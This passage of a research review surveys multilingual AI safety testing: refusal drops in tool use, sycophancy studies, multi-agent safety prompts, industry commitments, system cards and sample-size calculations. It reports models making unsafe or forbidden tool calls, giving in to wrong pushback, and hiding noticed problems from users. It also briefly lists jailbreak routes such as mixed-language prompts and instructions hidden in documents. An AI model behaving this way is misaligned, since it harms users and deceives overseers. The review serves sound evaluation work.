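The last column exaggerates the effect of the setting, because it adds an instruction to act that the chat version didn't have. But having tools available was enough on its own to lower refusals by 6 to 39 percentage points. The scoring changed at the same step, from a model judge to software that looked for specific tool calls. A confused model that makes no call can't count as complying, so this change probably makes the drop look smaller than it was.

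The models' internal vectors still separated harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were available, but the models needed a much stronger signal of harm before they refused. Oppong and colleagues suggested a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing in African languages, but it was unclear whether the models understood those requests. There is little doubt that the models understood the requests in the tool-use tests, because the same models refused most of the same requests in chat.

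In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each written in a chat version and in versions for a model with tools. Under ordinary prompting, the models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. Differences in wording may explain some of this, because only the tool versions named specific tools. Still, the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the only model in both studies, are fairly similar. It made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat, and its refusal rate fell by 28 points in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues.

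A low rate of unsafe tool calls doesn't always mean good judgement. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) reduced the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

Larger, more capable models have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models tools in six regulated fields and checked whether they attempted forbidden tool calls. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted none in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of Claude's lead came from not using tools at all. In runs where the models used tools, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Most requests included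 an attempt to override the model's safeguards, so models would probably be safer in ordinary use.

This study looked for runs in which a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final message, rather than comparing the runs with separate chats. With the neutral prompt, this happened in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs and 2% to 8% of the other models' runs. In some of these runs, the model may have opened a record, seen that it was private and declined to pass it on. Opening the record is still a failure, but a less serious one than revealing its contents.

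Results also varied by field. On average, models made no forbidden calls in 56% of runs in human resources and 54% in law, compared with 33% in pharmaceuticals and finance, 21% in IT infrastructure and 20% in education. Human resources and law were the two safest fields for every model. However, the scoring rules took account of which data the model requested only in pharmaceuticals and infrastructure. In the other fields, any use of a data-access tool counted as forbidden.

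The loss of refusals when models use tools is the best-replicated domain finding. Gupta and colleagues reproduced Cartagena and Teixeira's result with different models, and Rodríguez and colleagues cite two other teams that found a similar gap. None of these three studies varied the language, but the joint exercise on agents mentioned earlier found only a small advantage for English.

### Sycophancy in medicine, finance and software

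The pharmaceutical tests mostly covered access to data, such as patient records from a drug trial. A model could protect those records and still agree with a patient's wrong self-diagnosis. Some newer studies examine this kind of sycophancy. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests how models diagnose when patients hold beliefs of different strengths, and *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) looks at which features of a conversation make models give in.

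In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Writer, tested eight models on two sets of financial questions, one that supplied the relevant text and one that required the model to find it with tools. After each answer, a simulated user rejected it, proposed a wrong answer and asked the model to try again. The table shows accuracy before and after this pushback.

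| Model | Text supplied | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% → 84% | 36% → 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% → 87% | 67% → 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% → 45% | 62% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% → 69% | 65% → 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% → 71% | 40% → 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% → 76% | 50% → 22% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% → 70% | 51% → 30% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% → 66% | 47% → 27% |

(Sonnet's 45% may be an error, since the paper's other table gives the same figure for a different test.) Zhao and colleagues describe the drops as low to modest. That fits the GPT models, but Kimi lost more than half of its accuracy as an agent. Six of the eight models lost a larger share of their accuracy in the agent task than when they were given the text. Tool use may not be the cause, though, because the agent questions were also harder and models may abandon uncertain answers more easily.

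A second test held the questions constant and added invented user preferences that conflicted with the correct answers. Average accuracy across the eight models fell from 84% to 38% when the preferences were in the prompt, but only to 51% when a memory tool supplied them. Using tools therefore doesn't always make models more sycophantic.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a different kind of pressure in *XYEval*. They added a confident but wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks and tried them on five leading models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions answered without tools, scores fell by 6–16%. Losses on the tool benchmarks varied more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 47% on command-line tasks, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose slightly on one set of software problems. Losses also differed by domain within a single customer-service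 benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 48% on airline requests but only 3% on telecom requests.

Tools can also help a model recover from bad advice by letting it check whether a suggestion works. Even when Wu and colleagues told agents always to follow the wrong suggestion, the agents solved 50% to 61% of one set of software problems, partly by running tests. In the customer-service tasks, the three Gemini models' written reasoning usually showed that they had noticed the problem, but in 23% to 34% of those cases they didn't tell the user. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss on these tasks from 27% to 7%.

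Both teams found that sycophancy is often more harmful in tool tasks, but neither gave models the same task with and without tools. Future tests could also measure the damage more directly, as *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) does by checking whether an agent spoils correct work after a false accusation.

### Groups of agents

Safety instructions can have different effects when several agents interact. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, a version of the *Alignment Backfire* study, Fukui (2026) simulated groups of ten agents in a residential facility run by an authority figure. Over 15 turns, scripted events escalated from friction to coercion. The intervention was a prompt with instructions to refuse harmful or coercive acts and protect vulnerable people. It did not change the models' training. In the first experiment, Fukui gave the prompt to 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 agents. The prompt was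 always in English, but the agents talked to one another in English or Japanese.

The main outcome was a "collective pathology index":

$$\text{CPI} = z(\text{monologue}) + z(\text{sexual}) - z(\text{protective})$$

Each term is based on the share of messages that contain private thoughts, sexual content or protective language. Software detects private thoughts from brackets or asterisks and the other two from keywords. The function $z$ converts each share into standard deviations above or below an average. A group one standard deviation above average on private thoughts, average on sexual content and one below average on protective language scores $1 + 0 - (-1) = 2$. Higher scores are meant to indicate less healthy behaviour.

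In English, the average score fell from 1.27 when no agents had the prompt to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Each condition had only 15 simulations, and the Japanese increase was barely significant (p = 0.038). The abstract describes the study's four experiments as preregistered, but the methods section calls this one exploratory.

In the fully prompted groups, however, Japanese-speaking agents refused more often than English-speaking ones when the script first introduced coercion (74% compared with 37%). Fukui argues that the Japanese agents mostly appealed to group harmony instead of defending a particular person. About 89% of their protective messages did this, compared with 41% in English. But the Japanese share was almost the same without the prompt, so these appeals alone don't explain why the prompt raised the score. In a later experiment, telling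 agents to address individuals by name didn't lower the score.

Fukui ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. Giving all the agents the prompt raised the score in eight languages and lowered it in the other eight. The largest increases were in Dutch, Italian and French, so the results don't follow a simple divide between Western and East Asian cultures. Taken together, the eight languages with increases showed no significant trend as more agents received the prompt, which suggests that the prompt mostly failed to help in those languages rather than backfired. The difference between the two groups of languages came entirely from private thoughts, not from sexual or protective content, so it may reflect how the model writes in each language as much as how safely the agents behaved.

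A second index, for "dissociation", rose in 15 of the 16 languages. Its formula adds the measure of protective language instead of subtracting it, so a prompt that encourages such language will tend to raise the index even if nothing else changes.

The 16-language experiment used only Llama 3.3 70B. In a final experiment with 80 simulations, Fukui compared Llama, GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model in English and Japanese. The prompt lowered the English score in all three, but only Llama showed the reversal in Japanese. The 16-language pattern may also be specific to Llama.

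The abstract's conclusion that safety validated in English doesn't transfer to other languages is much broader than the cross-model check supports. All the evidence comes from one author and one scenario, and so few simulations could have missed small reversals in the other two models. A useful replication would repeat the Dutch, Italian and French tests with GPT-4o mini and Qwen, and measure refusals as well as the index.

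## What developers and governments check before global release

A developer that releases a model worldwide has to decide which languages to test it in, how thoroughly to test it in each and what to do if it fails in any of them. In February 2026, several leading developers promised to test in more languages. But when Anthropic published safety results for a new model that September, it combined seven languages into one figure, which can hide a much higher rate of unsafe answers in one of them.

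### The New Delhi commitments

Companies made this promise in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at a global AI summit in India. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signers, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. At the same summit, 88 countries and international organisations adopted a separate, non-binding agreement on inclusive AI, the New Delhi Declaration.

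Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes two voluntary commitments by companies. One is to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their AI systems. The other is to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South, so that models become more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets.

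Nolan mentions no list of languages, minimum score or deadline. Reliability is broader than safety, so a company might keep its promise by testing general knowledge and never measure refusals in another language. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out risks such as child safety and loss of control.

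Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the multilingual commitment a major step but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent organisations to run evaluations, and companies to regularly publish detailed results from their own tests. The commitment on usage data could help if companies broke the data down by language, because outsiders could then see where many people rely on untested safeguards.

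### Tests for the most severe risks

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include several of the signers. In July 2026, its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* set out how to test whether models help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

According to the brief, safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and when it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource ones. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, and tests for these severe risks are especially concentrated in English. When safeguards fail in another language, it is often unclear whether the model, the filters around it or both are responsible. The gap in training is probably the most important one for users, because it suggests that safety in most languages depends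 heavily on cross-lingual transfer.

The forum cites studies by Shen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can get worse outside English. But over a third of the configurations in the second study were least safe in English, so developers need to measure the gap between languages and can't assume its direction.

Testing only in English can also underestimate what a model can do, since some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. The forum recommends measuring uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. This requires a separate baseline for each language, because an answer that adds little to an English web search might add a lot for someone whose language has few technical sources online.

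No developer can test all of the roughly 7,000 languages in depth, so the forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get the full set of tests, a second group would get basic ones, and low-resource languages would have a minimum safety standard. Developers would choose the high-priority languages based partly on how many people speak them and partly on where dangerous groups operate. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages than this, because an attacker can pick any language the model understands, however few people use it. Attackers can also mix languages in one prompt, write a language in a different script, or hide foreign-language instructions in a document that an agent will read.

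The forum recommends that native speakers carry out the test attacks and that developers check models used as judges separately in each language. It also recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of as a single score, and testing the model separately from the finished product. The brief doesn't report how much of this the forum's members already do.

Tests for severe risks are unusually hard to staff. A biological weapons test in Korean needs native speakers who are also experts in biology. Export controls may limit who can see the prompts, and a translator or online translation service could leak dangerous details. The forum suggests that national AI safety institutes could bring together the right experts and provide secure facilities. Governments have some experience working together on tests in different languages, but their joint ten-language exercise covered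 models that were already public, so it wasn't a condition of release.

### What system cards report

A system card is a report on safety and capabilities that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic tested the model without standing instructions, as other companies can use it through the API (the interface for building products), and with the standing instructions it gets on Anthropic's site, claude.ai.

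| Setting | Unsafe response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 5.33% | 0% |
| claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.34% |

These figures combine all seven languages, and Anthropic gives no separate result for English. They still limit how large a gap between languages could be. If each language had the same number of prompts, one language could have an unsafe response rate of 20% on the API while the other six averaged 2.9%, but no language could have a rate above 3.3% on claude.ai, even if every unsafe answer were in that language. The claude.ai results are therefore fairly reassuring for all seven languages, but the API results could hide a serious weakness in one of them.

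The API rate is probably higher than users would experience. Anthropic graded strictly, counting many answers that discouraged drug use but included details on safer use, and it tested without some of the safeguards it applies in production. Still, the API rate was about eleven times the claude.ai rate. A company that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get claude.ai's instructions, so it needs to test that product itself.

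The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. The tests of harmful requests covered seven languages, all high-resource except Hindi, which researchers classify differently. Anthropic tested the model's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, where its average accuracy was 94.0%.

The sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discuss results by type of harm or attack and don't mention the prompts' languages. Many prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, so some may not have been in English, but readers can't tell how the model did on those.

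Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated seven models, including two of Google's, with tests spanning 18 languages. Such reports apply the same method to every company's models, which makes comparisons easier. But they usually come out after release, and their results may not apply to newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which came out eight months after this January report.

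### Choosing how to protect each language

The cheapest option is to rely on English safety training. In the refusal experiment with twelve European languages, English training removed most unsafe answers but left the larger model with a serious weakness in Slovenian. It is a reasonable starting point for high-resource languages if a test in each language confirms it worked.

Adding translated training data costs little more and can reach languages that have no safety data of their own. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Cohere did this for its Aya 101 model. The team used another model to generate refusals to known harmful prompts, then used machine translation to extend the data to cover 101 languages. Human experts found that training on this data reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%, although the general quality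 of the model's answers fell. Translation errors could also teach the model to refuse harmless requests, because a harmful prompt that becomes harmless in translation is still paired with a refusal.

Translation also can't supply questions that English speakers wouldn't think to ask. Bhatia and colleagues point out that tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated English health test may leave out what Indian patients want to know. For the Samiksha test suite, developers worked with Indian community health workers, who could tell them which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. Native data and raters are the best option where local norms or vocabulary matter, but also the most expensive. A developer with a small budget should probably spend it on native test prompts first, since a few hundred can show whether cheaper training worked.

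Developers can also add a multilingual safety classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Its main advantage is that developers can improve it without retraining the model. In the *AIR-BENCH Live* tests, two companies' filters stopped every harmful prompt in all four languages. But classifiers can have the same weaknesses as models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that mixed-language prompts can get past filters trained mostly on one language at a time.

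A filter can make a model safer in every language while widening the relative gap between them. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Swahili, and its filter catches 90% of those answers in English but only 60% in Swahili. The rates fall to 0.5% and 4%, so the Swahili rate goes from twice the English rate to eight times it. A stricter filter in Swahili would catch more unsafe answers but also block more harmless requests. Anthropic accepts this trade-off for cybersecurity, where it deliberately lets its classifiers for Fable 5.1 block some harmless uses.

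The last option is to limit the service in languages where the model fails the safety checks. This makes the most sense for risky features. For instance, a developer could turn off an agent's payment feature in Khmer but still let people use the model to translate letters. Withdrawing a language completely would leave its speakers without the service, and some might switch to a less safe model. It also wouldn't stop attackers unless the product could reliably detect and block the language, including when they mix it with another one.

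### How many prompts a release test needs

Suppose a developer knows that a model's unsafe response rate in English is around 5% and wants to find out if the rate in Swahili is as high as 10%. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power. This means that if the two rates are really the same, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference, and if they are 5% and 10%, it has an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of prompts needed in each language is

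$$n = \frac{\Big(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.05, $p_2$ is 0.10 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.075. The constants $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.842$ come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The first square root is 0.3725 and the second is 0.3708, so

$$n = \frac{(0.730 + 0.312)^2}{0.05^2} = \frac{1.086}{0.0025} \approx 435$$

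With only 100 prompts per language, the power drops to about 27%, so the test would miss the difference nearly three times out of four. Even if the model gave 5 unsafe answers in English and 10 in Swahili, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 12 percentage points, which includes zero. With 100 prompts, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a problem only if the Swahili rate were about 17%.

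A developer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass has an incentive to test less, because smaller tests are less likely to detect a real difference. A better rule is to pass a language only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate of unsafe answers is below a fixed limit, such as 10%. A language with 5 unsafe answers to 100 prompts would fail, because the interval is about 2% to 11%. With 22 unsafe answers to 435 prompts, nearly the same rate, it would pass, because the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%.

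Testing more languages, by contrast, increases the number of false alarms. If a developer compares thirty languages with English at the 5% significance level, and the model is equally safe in all of them, the tests will still produce 1.5 false alarms on average. The standard correction divides the 5% by thirty, but this makes real differences harder to detect. The table shows the chance of detecting a rate of 10% in any one language.

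| Prompts per language | 5% level | Corrected for thirty languages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 4% |
| 435 | 80% | 36% |
| 880 | 98% | 80% |

The correction roughly doubles the number of prompts needed. It may not be worth using for a release test, because a false alarm only means testing one language again with new prompts, while a missed difference leaves that language's speakers with weaker protection. It would usually be better to keep the 5% level and retest every language that fails.

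The calculation assumes that every prompt is different. Testing a model on the same 44 prompts ten times each is less informative than testing it on 440 different prompts once each. If the developer uses translations of the same prompts in both languages, it can compare the answers in pairs and may need fewer prompts. More prompts can't correct for a model judge that misses unsafe answers in Swahili, so native speakers need to grade at least a sample of the answers.

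### The cost of testing and of not testing

Developers need a separate test for over-refusal, with about 435 harmless prompts per language if they want to detect a similar difference. In English and thirty other languages, the two tests together would produce 26,970 answers. If native speakers spent three minutes grading each one, the work would take about 1,350 hours, which is less than a year of full-time work for one person. Writing the prompts and repeating the tests for every new model would add to this, but a company that can train a leading model can afford it. Tests for severe risks would cost far more per prompt because so few people are qualified to write and grade them.

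The harm from not testing a language depends on how many people use it. A language might have 10 million requests a month, of which 10,000 are harmful and 100,000 are harmless but sensitive, such as questions about medicines. If the model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests 5 percentage points more often than in English, users get 500 more harmful answers a month. If it also refuses the sensitive requests 5 points more often, they get 5,000 more unnecessary refusals. Most of those refusals will matter much less than a harmful answer, but some will go to people who needed medical information and had nowhere else to ask.

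In a language with a thousandth of the traffic, the same weaknesses would cause one extra harmful answer every two months and five extra refusals a month, while the test would cost just as much. This is the main argument for tiers. But tiers based on the number of users would put the same communities last every time, and attackers could still use those languages.

Sharing the work would lower the cost of testing in small languages. If one institute wrote and protected a good set of prompts in Lao, every developer could have its models tested on them. The Frontier Model Forum expects a growing need for shared tests of this kind for severe risks, with restricted access and regular updates to keep the prompts out of training data.
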